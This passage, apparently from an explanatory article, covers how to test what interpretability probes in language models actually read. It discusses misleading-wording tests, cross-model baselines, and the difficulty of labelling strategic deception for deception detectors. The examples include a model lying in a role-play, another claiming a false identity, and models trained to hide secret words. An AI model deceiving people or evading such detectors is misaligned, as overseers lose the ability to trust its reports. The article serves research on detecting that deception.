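Researchers can write examples whose wording suggests the wrong label, instead of comparing scores on ordinary text. Choo and colleagues did this for their probes of what a request requires, labelling each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks for an action that changes something. One misleading request mentioned a report called "Current Stock", gave its count of USB-C cables as 44, and then asked for that count. The title suggests a live inventory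 lookup, but the number is already in the request.

The probes read the hidden state just before the reply in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two baseline classifiers used words and letter sequences, and a third used E5, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right. Guessing would do so 12.5% of the time.

| Test set | Probes | Text-only classifiers |
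|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary requests | 92.5% to 94.8% | 83.3% to 86.0% |
| 220 misleading requests | 58.2% to 62.3% | 35.9% to 38.6% |

The probes' lead grew from about 10 points to more than 20, so they relied less on wording than the baselines did. But they still lost about a third of their accuracy, which suggests that wording contributes to their scores.

The probe's advantage was also clearer on some of the three questions than on others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe correctly identified whether a request changes something in 71 of the 73 misleading cases aimed at that question, compared with 58 for the best baseline. For whether a request needs outside information, the probe was correct in 56 of 77 cases and the best baseline in 50.

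These examples separate the requirement from the wording, but not from the model's upcoming reply. A chat model without tools may begin its reply to "Set an alarm" with an apology, and a probe just before the reply could read that upcoming apology. Choo and colleagues also asked the models to classify the ordinary requests in words, with four worked examples, and the models got all three labels right only 54% to 69% of the time. The probes therefore probably don't read a ready-made classification, but they may still read the upcoming reply to the original request.

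### A probe on another model

Another model can serve as a baseline if it reads the same prompts but didn't produce the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave 100 requests to Llama-3.3-70B that conflict mildly with the values models learn in training, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of the 100. The study then used a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would ask one.

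With 8,192 weights and 100 examples, a probe can fit any labels, so Jalal-Kamali tested it only on prompts it hadn't seen and set the penalty on large weights without using those prompts. Jalal-Kamali also repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to get baseline scores. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes (0.5 by chance), rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 on, peaking at 0.866.

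This probe is named after the model's behaviour, but it may instead be reading a property of the prompt, such as ambiguity, which invites clarifying questions. To test this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, to predict what the 70B model would do. It reached 0.72, so more than half of the large model's lead over chance was available from a model that never produced these responses.

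The remaining gap of 14 points is consistent with the probe reading something about the 70B model's own upcoming response. Jalal-Kamali also changed how often the model asked for clarification by steering along a related direction. But the larger model may instead represent the prompt in more detail, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges. With 100 prompts, the gap is also uncertain by roughly 11 points either way. The small model may have been about to ask for clarification on some of the same prompts, which would make the baseline too strong. A second model of similar size that responds differently would be a better comparison.

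If an equally good probe can be built for a model that answers differently, this suggests that a probe named after a concept reads something in the prompt, either the concept or the wording, rather than the model's coming answer. A lower score on the other model supports neither interpretation unless the two models are equally capable.

### When no labelled disagreement cases exist

A developer who has never caught a model lying has no labelled disagreement cases for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the lack of well-labelled examples is the main bottleneck in research on deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an example of this, a researcher has to know what the model believes and intends.

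Their examples show how easily this goes wrong. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the lie, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. In another, the prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen so firmly under questioning that Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed its belief about itself, in which case the false statement wasn't a lie.

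A model's written reasoning can supply some labels, since a stated intent to deceive is strong evidence of deception. But a developer who relies on these labels counts all unstated deception as honest, and can't tell whether a detector picks up deception or only reasoning that mentions it. Fine-tuning a model to hold a false belief doesn't remove the problem either, because researchers then have to check whether the model really holds that belief.

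A developer without labelled examples of deception can still run some tests. The easiest is to change the answer format, either by assigning new letters to "true" and "false" on every trial or by presenting statements without a question. If the probe's scores stay the same under new letters, it doesn't depend on a particular output token. But it could still read the answer's meaning, which matches the concept as often as before. Without a question, the model may still predict how a text containing a false statement will continue, and the probe could read that prediction.

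Harmless tasks can provide real disagreement cases. A model can play a game in which it has to give the wrong answer, or it can keep a secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses models fine-tuned to hide one of five words, such as "moon" or "leaf". Probes could still tell these models apart when the researchers controlled the text of the reply, so the difference didn't come from the words the models produced.

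However, each hidden word belongs to its own fine-tuned models, and examples from the same saved model could appear in both the training and test sets. The probe may therefore be detecting the model rather than the word. Training several models per word and testing on models excluded from the probe's training data would separate the two. Even then, a good result on a secret the model was trained to keep would not show whether a model that deceives for its own purposes represents the truth, or its intent, in the same directions.

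Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic deception, and that a developer needs evidence that they work before taking a costly step, such as pausing a deployment, because of a probe's score. They don't claim that these detectors will fail.

If the tests don't show what a probe reads, the developer can make a narrower claim. For example, the claim could be that a probe trained on instruction pairs separates one model's replies under honest and deceptive instructions, with an AUROC of 0.95 on new wordings. That would be true whether the probe reads the instruction, the intent or the coming answer, and other researchers can check it. It leaves open how often the probe would catch a model that deceives without being told to.
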